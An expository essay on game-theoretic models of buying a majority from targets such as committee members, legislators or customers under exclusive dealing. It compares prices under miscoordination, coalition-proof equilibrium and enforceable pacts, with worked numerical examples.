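# What it costs to buy a majority when the targets can coordinate

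## Why a majority can sometimes be bought for almost nothing

An outsider who wants something from a group can try to pay its members one at a time. Lobbyists do this with legislators, and a monopolist may do it with customers who might otherwise switch to a new rival. Economists model such cases as the same game. A *buyer* offers members money to support a decision, and each member who receives an offer, called a *target*, accepts or refuses. The buyer succeeds if acceptances reach a *threshold*, which in a committee is usually a simple majority. Every target is worse off if the buyer succeeds, so the group would refuse without payment.

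In several models published since about 1990, a buyer can under some conditions win a majority for almost nothing, even though one would expect the buyer to have to pay at least what the targets stand to lose. The group then takes a decision that hurts all of its members.

### A committee of three

Dal Bó (2004), in *Bribing Voters*, has an example small enough to check by hand. Three neighbours own a green area in common. A developer proposes to buy it very cheaply and cover it with houses, and the sale goes through if at least two of the three vote for it. Say that each neighbour loses 1 if that happens, so that the committee as a whole loses 3. Now let the developer offer each neighbour a penny (0.01) for a yes vote, whatever the result. What a neighbour ends up with depends on the other two:

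| | Neither of the others votes yes | One of the others votes yes | Both of the others vote yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote yes | +0.01 | −0.99 | −0.99 |
| Vote no | 0 | 0 | −1 |

In the right-hand column, both of the other members vote yes, so the sale passes and the third member loses 1 however they vote. Their vote affects only whether they get the penny, so they do better by taking it. The same is true for each of the three, which makes "everyone accepts a penny" a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The developer spends three cents and the committee loses 3, whereas nobody would have lost anything if all three had refused.

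In the middle column the neighbour is *pivotal*, meaning that this one vote decides whether the developer succeeds. A pivotal neighbour would want at least 1 for a yes vote, because that vote causes a loss of 1. But with three yes votes and a threshold of two, nobody is pivotal, so no neighbour's yes vote causes a loss to charge for.

A pivotal yes vote also costs each of the other two neighbours 1, a harm economists call an *externality*. Segal's *Contracting with Externalities* (1999) built a general model in which each target's payoff depends on every target's dealings with the buyer, and showed that corporate takeovers, debt workouts and exclusive contracts all fit it. Segal traced the bad outcomes under binding public offers to what happens to a target who stays out of the deal. The worse that target's position, the less the buyer has to pay. In the committee, a neighbour who holds out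 alone ends up with −1, so accepting a penny leaves that neighbour better off.

In the left-hand column, unanimous refusal is not quite stable, because a neighbour who votes yes alone gains a penny and does no harm. One neighbour will take the penny while the other two, now both pivotal, refuse, and the sale still fails. The same offer can therefore leave everyone worse off by 0.99 or leave nobody worse off. The bad outcome is a case of *miscoordination*, in which all the targets accept because each expects the others to, though all would be better off refusing together. Game theorists would say it is not coalition-proof, because two neighbours could escape it by jointly changing to a plan that both would want to keep to.

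A single owner who bore the whole loss would have charged the developer 3. Spreading the decision over several people makes the bribe a hundred times smaller here, even though it seems to protect against bribery.

### The case for full compensation

Scholars associated with the University of Chicago had argued that such cheap purchases could not happen in exclusive dealing, where a customer promises not to buy from a seller's rivals. Aaron Director and Edward Levi made the argument in 1956, and Robert Bork gave the best-known version in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978).

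In *Exclusive Dealing*, Ramseyer and Rasmusen (2014) illustrate Bork's reasoning with numbers. Ninety retailers buy from nine suppliers at $10 a unit, and each retailer buys 30 units. One supplier asks the retailers to sign exclusive contracts, after which it will charge $25. A retailer who signs will buy only 15 units. It will pay $15 more for each, or $225 in all, and lose $112.50 of gains on the units it no longer buys, so it will want a signing bonus of $337.50. But the supplier earns only $225 per retailer from the higher price.

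The gap does not depend on these figures. A monopoly price ends some trade that benefited the customer, and the seller gains nothing from the lost trade. A seller who has to offer *full compensation*, a payment equal to everything the target loses, will therefore always find exclusion too expensive. Bork concluded that the contracts customers do sign must have some other purpose, such as protecting a supplier's investment in marketing, and that courts should treat them as legal.

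That view has greatly influenced judges and policy. But, as *Exclusive Contracts with Cournot Competition* (2020) points out, it implicitly assumes that every customer is pivotal. This is true in the retailer example, because eight other suppliers would serve even a single retailer at $10, so anyone who refuses the contract keeps the low price whatever the others do. The same would be true of the committee if the sale needed all three votes. Each neighbour could block it alone and would demand 1, so the developer would have to pay 3.

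### Customers who cannot coordinate

In *Naked Exclusion* (1991), Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley assume that a rival seller has a minimum efficient scale, a volume of sales below which its costs are too high for it to compete. If there are 100 customers and the rival needs 15 of them, the monopolist can keep it out by signing 86 to exclusive contracts. A customer who expects the other 99 to sign expects to pay the monopoly price whether or not they sign too. Signing therefore costs that customer nothing, and the monopolist can get them to sign for a token payment.

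The retailer example changes in the same way once the suppliers have fixed costs. Ramseyer and Rasmusen assume that each supplier has fixed costs of $400 a year and a lower unit cost of $8 on the first 200 units, so it must sell 200 units to break even. A supplier left with one retailer would lose $340 and leave the market. A retailer who refuses while the other 89 sign would therefore end up buying from the monopolist at $25 anyway, without the bonus. A bonus of $1 is now enough to get its signature, compared with $337.50 before.

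In another equilibrium, nobody signs and the rival enters. This is more stable than refusal in the committee, because a customer who signs alone stays tied to the monopolist while everyone else enjoys the low price. Which equilibrium occurs depends on what customers expect of each other, and Rasmusen and colleagues list some reasons why the monopolist may have an advantage. It controls the timing, and can make sudden offers that expire before customers can talk to each other. Customers may also take the offer as a sign that the scheme will work, since a seller has no reason to make an offer it expects to fail. And staying with the existing seller is familiar. But they concede that "exclusion is unlikely if customers can communicate easily."

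They also make a stronger claim that is harder to accept. They argue that if the monopolist could afford to fully compensate enough customers to reach the threshold, customers will foresee its success and sign for nothing. But if the monopolist offers them nothing, customers may still expect one another to refuse, even though it could afford to pay.

The economists Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston later corrected the analysis. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000), in a short reply also titled *Naked Exclusion*, thanked them and restated the conditions. If the targets expect the scheme to succeed and cannot coordinate against it, "no single victim has any bargaining power." They also acknowledged that the Supreme Court's three leading cases on exclusive dealing violate the theory's assumptions, and that nobody could tell from those cases whether exclusion of this kind ever happens. Ramseyer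 and Rasmusen later suggested that Microsoft's campaign against the browser company Netscape might fit, because Microsoft could plausibly have hoped to destroy its smaller rival. If a rival is only weakened, customers who refuse the scheme can still buy from it.

### Cheap legislators

The economist Gordon Tullock noticed that interest groups seem to get favours from politicians worth far more than they pay for them. This is called the *Tullock paradox*. For example, *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) reports that the American sugar industry gave $192,000 in contributions in 1985 and kept a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years.

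Rasmusen and Ramseyer (1994), in *Trivial Bribes and the Corruption Ban*, explained the paradox by adapting the exclusive-dealing model. The externality comes from voters, who often punish a whole party or legislature for a bad law because following every legislative vote takes effort. A member can therefore lose office over what colleagues did.

In one example, a legislature has five members, and a statute needs three votes to pass. If it passes, each legislator loses 10, regardless of how they voted, and the lobbyist gains 14. If it fails, each legislator who voted for it loses 5. An autocrat who bore the whole loss of 50 would never sell the statute for 14. Legislators who expect the statute to fail would each need a bribe of 5, so three votes would cost 15, more than the lobbyist would gain. But if every legislator expects the others to vote yes, each expects to lose 10 whichever way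 they vote, so a tiny bribe is enough. The lobbyist may then get the statute for almost nothing, even though the legislators lose 50 in total.

Rasmusen and Ramseyer use the Yazoo land sale as a historical example. In 1795 the state of Georgia sold 35 million acres, in what is now Alabama and Mississippi, to four companies for $500,000, or about a cent and a half an acre. They report that the legislators involved took bribes of about $1,000 each and that all but two lost their seats at the next election. A legislature under new control annulled the sale in 1796. Congress later spent $5 million to settle the claims of people who had acquired land from the companies.

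The price was low, but the case fits the model only loosely. New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Yazoo Land Fraud* reports that the scheme's leader, Senator James Gunn, arranged gifts of land as well as money, so $1,000 may understate what a vote cost. A majority of legislators reportedly favoured selling the territory some weeks before the act became law. The sale's opponents targeted the officials tainted by the deal, whereas voters in the simple model punish all legislators alike. Rasmusen and Ramseyer's fuller version allows for a personal penalty on those who vote for a statute that passes, and this penalty sets a minimum for the bribe. Yazoo is good evidence that legislators can sell their votes for little money and ruin themselves by doing so, but weaker evidence that they did it because each thought the others would.

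The modern figures need even more care, because Ansolabehere and colleagues doubt that campaign contributions are mainly purchases. About 21 million Americans gave an average of about $115 each in the 2000 election, which looks more like taking part in politics than investing in it. Only about one in four of the earlier studies they reviewed supported the idea that contributions buy legislators' votes. They also object to models of cheap influence because such large returns should attract other donors, who would bid up the price. Dal Bó answers that even a very small cost of entering the contest can keep rivals out. That addresses the objection to the model's logic, but it does not make low contributions evidence that somebody is buying majorities.

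### What makes the price low

Miscoordination keeps the price low in all these examples, but a buyer has other ways to pay less than the damage. One is to *divide and conquer*, paying some targets well so that the rest can be paid little or nothing. The developer could offer two neighbours 1.01 each and the third nothing. Each of the two does better by voting yes whatever the others do. The sale passes for 2.02, though the committee loses 3, and the third neighbour loses 1 without compensation. This costs much more than three cents, but it does not depend on anyone expecting the worst.

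Dal Bó's developer has a cleverer scheme, called the *pivotal bribe*. The developer offers each voter a penny for a yes vote, plus full compensation only if that vote is decisive. When all three vote yes, no single vote is decisive, so the developer never owes the compensation.

These schemes can differ in whether they survive when the targets coordinate. Two neighbours facing the penny offer can promise each other to refuse, and neither will want to break the promise, because doing so would bring on the loss. A neighbour offered 1.01 does want to break it. Rasmusen and Ramseyer make a similar distinction for legislators, who they argue can get bribes that cover their costs just by negotiating with one another, but must be able to enforce their agreements to collect anything close to what the statute is worth to the lobbyist.

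To test a claim that some group would sell itself cheaply, an analyst first needs to establish who loses what, how many acceptances the buyer needs, and whether the targets have no contact, can talk without making binding commitments, or can make pacts they can enforce. The analyst then works out the price separately for offers made to everyone at once, offers made one at a time, and payments that depend on how the other targets answer. The next steps are to add whatever defences the group could adopt and compare the prediction with what people have done in laboratory experiments. Only then should the result be applied to a new setting, such as human groups dealing with an AI.

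## Deciding what it means for targets to coordinate

When the developer offers each of the three neighbours a penny, two of them can avoid the loss by agreeing to refuse. Whether the agreement holds depends on how the neighbours can coordinate. Game theorists define coordination in several ways, ranging from a shared sense of which outcome is best to contracts that a court would enforce. An offer that fails under one definition can succeed under another, so anyone who claims that a group would sell itself cheaply has to say which definition they are using.

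### Four assumptions, from weakest to strongest

A model with no coordination at all allows the cheap purchase, because unanimous acceptance of a penny is a Nash equilibrium.

The weakest kind of coordination is for the targets to avoid any Nash equilibrium that is worse for all of them than another. *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (2021) gives this assumption some theoretical support. It studies games in which players have private preferences over the outcomes and talk before they choose. An equilibrium is communication-proof if a new chance to talk and renegotiate would leave it unchanged. In such an equilibrium the players never miscoordinate, and they play the outcome they all prefer whenever there is one. Often there isn't one, and the assumption also leaves out plans that would help some targets at the expense of the rest.

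*Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) studies *non-binding talk*, in which players can discuss their strategies freely but cannot make binding commitments. Any group may plan a joint change of strategy, but only one that its own members would carry out. A *coalition-proof equilibrium* is an outcome from which no group can gain by such a change.

*Strong equilibrium*, which the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1959, drops the condition about carrying the plan out. An outcome is a strong equilibrium if no group of any size can make all its members better off by changing their choices while everyone else's stay the same. Xue (1996), in *Coalitional Stability in Strategic Situations*, points out that this implicitly assumes that members of the group can make binding agreements with each other. If players can make binding agreements, there is no reason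 to consider only Nash equilibria.

The prisoner's dilemma shows the difficulty. *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium* (Moreno and Wooders, 1996) uses a version in which two players get 1 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and leaves the other with −1. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Both players would gain by cooperating, so it is not a strong equilibrium, and the game has none. But if they agreed to cooperate, each would gain by breaking the agreement.

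The strongest assumption is that targets can make an *enforceable pact*, an agreement backed by penalties or by payments among themselves. If members can pay one another, a plan only has to raise the group's total, because those who gain can compensate those who lose. Ray, in *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements*, explains that a single number, the coalition's overall worth, is then enough to describe what the coalition can achieve. The corresponding equilibrium concept requires that no coalition can raise its members' total. It is the most demanding of the concepts compared in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026). Any outcome that satisfies it is also a strong equilibrium, and every strong equilibrium is coalition-proof.

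### How the coalition-proof test works

The definition is recursive, so the test for a group uses the test for smaller groups. A plan passes the test for a single player if that player cannot do better while everyone else's choices stay fixed.

For two players, a plan is *self-enforcing* if neither would gain by changing alone. A self-enforcing plan is *coalition-proof* if no other self-enforcing plan would make both players better off.

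With three players, fixing one player's choice leaves a game between the other two, and fixing two players' choices leaves a decision for the third. A plan is self-enforcing if it passes the test in all of these smaller games. It is also coalition-proof if no other self-enforcing plan would make all three players better off. The definition for four players builds on the results for three, and so on.

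An outcome can therefore be coalition-proof even if everyone would prefer another Nash equilibrium. If a smaller group would abandon the preferred equilibrium, that equilibrium is not self-enforcing and cannot rule out any other outcome.

Moreno and Wooders prove that coalition-proofness has an equivalent definition, which is easier to apply to the committee. It first sets out which changes by players count. Any change by one player counts. A change by a larger group counts unless some smaller group inside it would gain from a further change that itself counts. An outcome is coalition-proof if no group can make a change that counts and makes all its members better off.

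### Testing the penny offer

Call the neighbours A, B and C, and keep the payoffs as before.

| Outcome | What the neighbours get | Who would gain by changing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three vote yes | −0.99 each | Any two, by refusing together | Nash equilibrium, but not coalition-proof |
| Two vote yes | −0.99 for each yes, −1 for the no | Any one of the three | Not a Nash equilibrium |
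| One votes yes | 0.01 for the yes, 0 for each no | Nobody | Coalition-proof and strong |
| All three vote no | 0 each | Any one, by taking the penny | Not a Nash equilibrium |

If all three are about to accept, A and B can agree to refuse and get 0 instead of −0.99. Neither would break this agreement, so their joint change counts, and "everyone accepts" fails the test.

Unanimous refusal fails too, because one neighbour acting alone would take the penny. That leaves the outcome in which one neighbour accepts and the other two refuse. The neighbour with the penny already has the highest possible payoff and so won't join any other plan. If either or both of the others accepted, they would bring the loss on themselves.

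This outcome also satisfies the strongest assumption, since the committee as a whole can get at most one penny from the offer, and the weakest, since all three neighbours prefer it to unanimous acceptance. Any of the four kinds of coordination is therefore enough to defeat the penny offer. The neighbours still have to agree on who takes the penny, because if two of them take it, the sale passes.

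The definitions lead to different conclusions about the divide-and-conquer offer, which pays A and B 1.01 each for voting yes, whatever the result, and pays C nothing. When the sale passes, A and B each make a net gain of 0.01.

A and B could do much better by tossing a coin, with the winner voting yes and the loser voting no. If C also voted no, the sale would fail and the winner would keep the 1.01, so each could expect about 0.5 before the toss. But the loser would then get 0 by keeping the promise and 0.01 by breaking it. The plan is therefore not a valid objection under coalition-proofness, and the developer's scheme succeeds. Under strong equilibrium, the plan is a valid objection. Since A and B vote yes in every Nash equilibrium, the game has no strong equilibrium. If A and B can make an enforceable pact, they can carry out the plan, and the developer pays 1.01 but the sale fails.

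The 1.01 offer succeeds against non-binding talk because of a more general result. Moreno and Wooders show that if repeatedly eliminating choices that are always worse leaves only one outcome, that outcome is coalition-proof. So if a buyer pays each target enough to make accepting the better choice whatever the other targets do, talk alone won't lead them to refuse.

### Offers that targets answer in stages

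A buyer may also approach targets one after another, in which case a group's plan must cover what members will do after each possible answer. Bernheim and colleagues proposed a second concept for such games, *perfectly coalition-proof equilibrium*. It requires that at every later stage, whatever has happened so far, the rest of the plan must itself be perfectly coalition-proof in the game that remains. Bernheim and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria II*, applied both concepts to problems such as how established firms deter a new rival.

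Suppose that A answers the penny offer first, in public, and B and C then vote at the same time. B and C want the penny to go to one of them, so they threaten to both vote yes and let the sale through if A takes it. The threat is credible if we consider only individual incentives, because once A has voted yes, B and C each do better by voting yes if the other does. But they could also agree to refuse, which would leave them with 0 each instead of −0.99, and neither would want to break that agreement. The threat is therefore not perfectly coalition-proof, and A can safely take the penny because B and C will refuse.

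Talk can weaken a group as well as help it, because members who can discuss their votes again after someone has sold out may talk one another out of punishing the sale.

Miller and Watson (2025), in *Coalitions and Recurrent Negotiation in Multilateral Relational Contracts*, find a similar weakness in games that repeat indefinitely. Some players, the insiders, negotiate a plan for everyone, including outsiders who take no part in the negotiation. The insiders' only power is to coordinate what people do, and they cannot commit not to renegotiate. Under some conditions on the game, their promises to outsiders hold only until the next renegotiation. If they renegotiate every period, they can influence an outsider only by paying within that period, although they can still use future rewards and punishments to make one another contribute to the payment.

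Miller and Watson have climate agreements in mind, but their argument also applies to targets. Suppose B and C run a residents' association that A has not joined, and developers keep making offers. If the association reconsiders its plans before every offer, it cannot get A to refuse by promising to do A a favour next year, but it could pay A on the day of the offer.

### Objections to the concept

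Coalition-proof equilibria do not always exist. Moreno and Wooders give an example from the game theorists Ezra Einy and Bezalel Peleg in which any two of three players can split five units, with 3 going to one and 2 to the other, and leave the third player with nothing. If A has 3 and B has 2, C can offer B 3 to form a new pair. A, now left with nothing, can offer C 3, and B can then offer A 3, which restores the original split. No outcome is coalition-proof. If a buyer's offers make targets compete in this way over who gets paid, coalition-proofness does not predict the price.

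A coalition-proof equilibrium does exist under some broad conditions. Moreno and Wooders report a result by the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts for games in which a choice becomes more attractive the more people make it. If each player is also worse off the more others make that choice, then the equilibrium in which people make it least is coalition-proof. The retailers with the $1 signing bonus fit this description, because a retailer gains from signing only if enough others sign to drive out the rival suppliers, and each signature by another retailer brings the monopoly price closer. The coalition-proof outcome is therefore that nobody signs. The committee does not fit, because a member no longer gains from voting yes when one other neighbour votes yes, but gains again when both do.

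Liu and colleagues suggest measuring how unstable each outcome is, rather than requiring complete stability. For each outcome, they find the coalition that could gain most per member by changing its plan, then look for the outcome where this gain is smallest. Such an outcome always exists, although it can be very hard to compute in large games. In the committee, the largest gain per member is about 0.99 when everyone accepts, 0.01 when everyone refuses, and 0 when one neighbour takes the penny. This measure seems fairer than a pass-or-fail test, which unanimous refusal would fail over a gain of only a penny.

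Another objection to the coalition-proof test is that it allows for further changes only by members of the group that moved first. In an example from *Negotiation-Proof Nash Equilibrium* (Xue, 1999), an agreement gives A and B 2 each and C 1. A and B can switch to a plan that gives them 3 each and C nothing, and neither would then want to change again, so the original agreement fails the test. But C would respond with a change that gives C 1, B 4 and A only 1. If A foresaw this, A would not join the switch.

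Xue also discusses an example by the economist Michael Chwe in which the test seems short-sighted. An agreement gives everyone 2, and A and B could switch to a plan worth 3 each. The switch does not count under the test, because A would then make a further change. But that change would give A and B 4 each, so it hardly seems a reason for B to refuse to switch. The example is less clear than Xue suggests, because B could then change again to get 5 and leave A with nothing. In Xue's alternative concept, players judge a joint change by the final agreement that the chain of reactions would lead to.

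The penny offer fails despite both objections. Once A and B refuse, C's best response is to keep taking the penny. The developer's response could matter more, since the developer may make a better offer after two refusals. But the developer is never part of a coalition of targets, so the test leaves out later offers unless the analyst includes them as further stages of the game.

The results also depend on what kinds of messages the targets can exchange. Moreno and Wooders describe a game in which A, B and C each choose heads or tails. If all three match, A and B win a penny each and C loses two. Otherwise C wins two and A and B lose a penny each. No coalition-proof equilibrium exists if the players choose independently, because A and B can always gain by jointly changing their choices. But if A and B secretly base their choices on the same coin toss, while C picks at random, everyone breaks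 even on average and no group can do better.

Shared signals can also remove an equilibrium. In another of their examples, two firms consider entering a market that has room for only one. If each enters with probability ½, the result is coalition-proof under the original definition, and each firm expects to lose ½. If the firms first announce whether they intend to enter, they can reduce the expected loss to 5/16, so the original equilibrium is no longer coalition-proof once firms can coordinate in this way.

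When the targets talk also matters. Einy and Peleg consider players who can plan a joint change only after each has received private advice on what to do. A player who expects the best possible payoff from following the advice will then reject a change that everyone would have welcomed before the advice arrived. Private offers from a buyer could have the same effect, because a target who already holds a generous offer has less reason to join a refusal than one who does not yet know what the buyer will pay.

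In *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, Gieczewski and Titova (2026) study one informed sender who chooses what evidence to show. Their coalitions consist of types the sender might be, such as a politician with good news and a politician with bad news. An equilibrium fails their test if some group of types could announce a change that only they are able and willing to join, and that would benefit them all if the audience understood it correctly. Here too, a coalition-proof equilibrium may not exist without further conditions. Their results do not transfer directly to targets, who have to find one another before they can agree on anything.

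### What to ask about a real group

An analyst should start by establishing which targets can talk to each other before their answers are due. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025) describes a suitable definition, because it starts from a list of the groups that can act jointly. The result is Nash equilibrium if the list contains only single players, and strong equilibrium if it contains every possible group. Real groups of targets usually fall somewhere in between.

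Targets can escape unanimous acceptance only if a group that can talk is large enough to bring acceptances below the threshold by refusing together. With *n* targets and a threshold of *k*, that takes *n* − *k* + 1 of them. In the committee, two neighbours are enough. In the exclusive-dealing example with 100 customers, where the monopolist needs 86 signatures, it takes 15. If those customers could talk only in separate groups of ten, no group could block the scheme, and all 100 might still sign for a token payment.

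If enough targets can talk, coalition-proofness is a reasonable starting point. If they have no contact but share a strong sense of what is best for everyone, the weakest assumption may be enough. That assumption needs some evidence, such as a record of the group avoiding bad outcomes, because the targets may not expect each other to refuse even if refusing would be better for all of them.

The analyst must also decide whether, and when, targets can see one another's answers. If they see earlier answers before giving their own, the analyst should model the offers in stages and use the perfect version of the test. If they vote in secret, a promise to refuse a penny can still hold, because anyone who breaks it causes their own loss. That deterrent is missing for a promise to refuse 1.01, and a secret ballot also makes it harder to find out who broke it.

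Finally, can the targets punish or pay one another? Disapproval may work as a penalty in a small community, but a threat does little to deter defection if the people who made it would rather not carry it out once someone has defected. The penalty also has to exceed what a member gains by defecting. After the coin toss, a fine of two cents would be enough to make the loser vote no, provided that A and B can check each other's votes and the developer does not raise the offer.

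## Pricing offers made to everyone at once

When a buyer makes offers to all the targets at once, the price depends on whether the targets can coordinate and whether the buyer has to treat them alike. Segal and Whinston (2000) work this out in the first three propositions of *Naked Exclusion: Comment*. Rasmusen and colleagues later accepted the paper's correction to the exclusive-dealing model.

The buyer in their game is an incumbent seller that wants to keep a rival out. It offers each customer a payment for signing an exclusive contract, and the customers see all the offers and answer at the same time. The rival then decides whether to enter. If it enters, it can sell only to free customers, meaning those who have not signed. Four quantities matter:

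- N is the number of customers.
- N* is the threshold, the number of signatures that keeps the rival out.
- π is the incumbent's profit from each customer who cannot buy from the rival.
- x* is what each of those customers loses by paying the monopoly price.

As Bork argued, the customer's loss x* is larger than the seller's gain π. If the rival stays out, the incumbent earns π from each of the N customers, signed or not, so exclusion is worth N × π to it. A customer who signs loses x* even if the rival enters, because the contract still binds them, while a customer who doesn't sign loses x* only if the rival stays out.

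### The same offer to everyone

If the incumbent has to offer every customer the same payment, it cannot profitably get them to sign when they can talk to each other. Customers who fail to coordinate may still all sign for no payment. But if the payment is below x*, customers are worse off all signing than all refusing, so those who can talk will agree to refuse. The agreement holds without enforcement, because anyone who broke it would collect the payment and lose the larger sum x*. To overcome it, the incumbent would have to pay all N customers at least x* each, and N × x* is more than the N × π it stands to gain.

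Bork's conclusion therefore holds for customers who can talk to each other, even when no single customer is pivotal, because their ability to refuse together replaces pivotality in his argument.

### Better offers to some

When the incumbent can offer different customers different amounts and the customers cannot coordinate, it can still get exclusion for nothing, with more than N* customers signing and none of them pivotal. It may also end up paying something, but never more than N* × x* in total, because for slightly more than that it could guarantee exclusion by making signing the better choice for N* customers whatever the others did. If exactly N* customers sign, each must receive x*, because each could let the rival in by refusing.

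Customers who coordinate can rule out the free version but not the expensive one. Suppose that fewer than N* customers have offers of x* or more. Even if all of those sign, the rest can agree to refuse, the rival will enter, and the ones who refused will lose nothing. None of them would want to break the agreement for a payment below x*. The incumbent therefore needs N* offers of x*, and it can offer the remaining customers nothing. It succeeds if

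N × π ≥ N* × x*.

If N = 100, π = 10 and x* = 14, exclusion is worth 1,000 to the incumbent. With a threshold of 71, it has to pay 994 and makes a profit of 6. The 71 signers break even, while the other 29 customers lose a total of 406. With a threshold of 72, the incumbent would have to pay 1,008, so it gives up.

In the original example, from Rasmusen and colleagues, the incumbent needed signatures from 86 of 100 customers. At these values of π and x*, 86 signatures would cost 1,204, more than the incumbent would gain, so customers who could talk to each other would be safe. Exclusion at that threshold pays only if the incumbent's gain is at least 86% of the customers' total loss.

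Each of the ninety retailers loses $337.50 under the monopoly price, and the supplier gains $225 from each. A rival has to sell 200 units to survive, and six unsigned retailers would buy only 180, so the supplier needs 84 signatures. If the retailers coordinated, those would cost $28,350. Exclusion is worth only $20,250 to the supplier, which would pay for 60 signatures, or two thirds of the group. The fraction is the same in any market with straight-line demand and a constant unit cost, because the customer's loss is always one and a half times the monopolist's gain.

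These results also show that Rasmusen and colleagues were wrong to claim that an incumbent only needs to be able to afford the payments. If customers can talk to each other, an incumbent that could pay 994 but offers nothing will get no signatures.

In the committee of three, the same rule gives a price of 2, or 2.02 with the extra cent on each payment. If the members could talk to each other and the developer had to make all three the same offer, it would have to pay 3, because an offer below 1 fails and an offer above 1 attracts everybody.

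A buyer that can offer members different prices pays coordinated targets only for the votes it needs. In a committee of 101 that decides by simple majority, it compensates 51 members and leaves the other 50 to bear their losses.

In *Strategic Buyers and Exclusionary Contracts*, Innes and Sexton (1994) had already modelled customers who can resist an incumbent by allying with one another and with an outside supplier. The incumbent can break up such an alliance by giving some customers better terms than others, and Innes and Sexton concluded that a ban on discrimination could prevent harmful exclusion. In the committee, such a ban would raise the price from 2 to 3. It would not help neighbours who cannot coordinate, because a penny for everyone is already a uniform offer.

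### When losses rise gradually

The arithmetic is simple when there is a sharp threshold, but in many settings each acceptance leaves the remaining holdouts a little worse off. Segal (2003) studied the general case in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*. The results depend on whether a target becomes more or less eager to accept as others accept.

If targets become more eager, a buyer who wants to be sure of success should rank them. Halac (2024), in *Contracting for Coordination*, a lecture on this line of research, sets out the method. The buyer puts the targets in some order and pays each one just enough to make accepting worthwhile if everyone earlier in the order accepts and everyone later refuses. For target i,

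payoff from accepting + payment = payoff from refusing,

with both payoffs calculated on that assumption. The first target will accept even if nobody else does. The second can work this out, and accepts even if nobody after them does, and so on down the line. With a tiny sum added to each payment, acceptance by everyone is the only equilibrium, and no other scheme that guarantees the same result costs less than the cheapest ranking.

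In an invented example, a buyer wants to sign up all three members of a group. A member who signs gets only the buyer's payment. A member who doesn't sign gets 1 if both of the others sign, 2 if only one does, and 3 if neither does.

Members who expect the others to sign compare the payment with the 1 they would get by holding out alone. The buyer can get all three to sign by paying them 1 each, for a total of 3.

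Members who coordinate would all refuse that offer and keep 3 each. To sign them all, the buyer pays the first member 3, the most that member could get by not signing. Once the first has signed, the other two can get at most 2 each, so the second signs for 2. The third, left alone, signs for 1. The total is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6.

Fully compensating the members would cost 9, because each began with 3. The buyer would also have to pay 9 if it had to offer coordinated members the same amount, since they would turn down anything below 3 each.

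How the buyer divides the 6 matters. Three offers of 2 would cost the same, but the members could all agree to refuse and have 3 each, and none of them would gain by breaking the agreement.

The threshold price is a special case of the ranking rule. In exclusive dealing, the seller has to pay x* to each of the first N* customers in the order. After that, the rival is certain to stay out, so the seller can sign the rest without paying them. The prices in the three examples compare as follows.

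| | Targets expect the worst | Targets coordinate, offers differ | Targets coordinate, same offer for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee of three, two votes needed | almost 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 100 customers, 71 signatures needed, loss of 14 each | almost 0 | 994 | 1,400 |
| Three members, losses rise gradually | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The members in the last row cannot be bought for almost nothing, even when they expect the worst, because someone who holds out alone still keeps something of value. An analyst should ask what the last holdout would keep before assuming that miscoordination lets a buyer get the group for free.

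Segal considers two restrictions on the buyer, which correspond to moving across the table. One stops the buyer from steering targets towards the equilibrium it prefers, and the other from offering different contracts to different targets. Both reduce trade when targets become more eager as others accept, and typically reduce the inefficiency. They have little or no effect when targets become less eager. Halac explains that in that case, a payment that is just enough when everyone else accepts is more than enough when fewer do, so the buyer does not have to worry about a second, worse equilibrium.

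Chan (2025), in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, shows that ranked offers are best for a wide range of beliefs about how the targets will behave, provided the buyer is pessimistic enough. The cut-off is a rule called *potential maximisation*, which picks one equilibrium by using a single function to track every player's incentive to switch. With two players and two choices, it picks the equilibrium that is less risky for players who are unsure of each other. Under this rule, the buyer in the 3, 6 and 9 example can succeed with three equal offers of 2, but not with any offers totalling less than 6. The price of 6 therefore holds under a weaker assumption than full coordination.

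Chan also works out which targets should come first. The order doesn't affect the total cost when the targets are identical. When some care less than others about the outcome, the buyer should start with them, because the first target has to be paid as though nobody else will accept. If one of the three members has half as much at stake as the others, putting that member first costs 1.5 + 2 + 1 = 4.5, while putting them last costs 3 + 2 + 0.5 = 5.5. In Chan's application to vote buying, the interest group starts with voters who are poor or care little about the outcome. The number of votes a person holds does not affect their place in the order.

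The vote-buying result does not apply directly to the committee, because Chan assumes that any two acceptances either always reinforce each other or always offset each other. In the committee, B's yes vote makes A's vote decisive if C refuses and irrelevant if C accepts.

The order can also change when the buyer has no money until it succeeds. In one of Halac's examples, a firm raises 10 from a small investor and 20 from a large one, when each could earn 10% safely elsewhere. The project's probability of success equals the capital raised divided by 30, and the firm can pay returns only if the project succeeds. If the firm wins over the large investor first, it has to promise that investor 15% and the small one 10%, for total returns of 4. In the reverse order, it has to promise the small investor 30% and the large one 10%, for a total of 5. A large early supporter makes success more likely,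 so the firm's promises to the next investor are worth more.

### Do targets need to see each other's offers?

So far, every target has been able to see what the buyer offered the others. In *Naked Exclusion with Private Offers*, Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2016) find that divide and conquer fails when customers see only their own offers, given two common assumptions about what a customer infers from an unexpected offer. This contradicts Segal and Whinston, who thought that hiding the offers would change little.

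A target with *passive beliefs* who receives an unexpected offer still assumes that everyone else has received the offers they were supposed to get. Suppose the three neighbours expect the developer to pay A and B 1 each and C nothing. The developer secretly withdraws B's offer and gives C a penny. C still assumes that A and B will vote yes, so C expects the sale to pass anyway and takes the penny. The sale passes with the votes of A and C, and the developer pays 1.01 instead of 2.

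In the example with 100 customers, the incumbent could drop 29 of the 71 customers it was supposed to pay and instead pay a penny each to the 29 it was supposed to ignore. This would cut its cost from 994 to 588.29. Since the incumbent always has this temptation, customers cannot reasonably expect it to make the 71 full payments, so the scheme is not an equilibrium.

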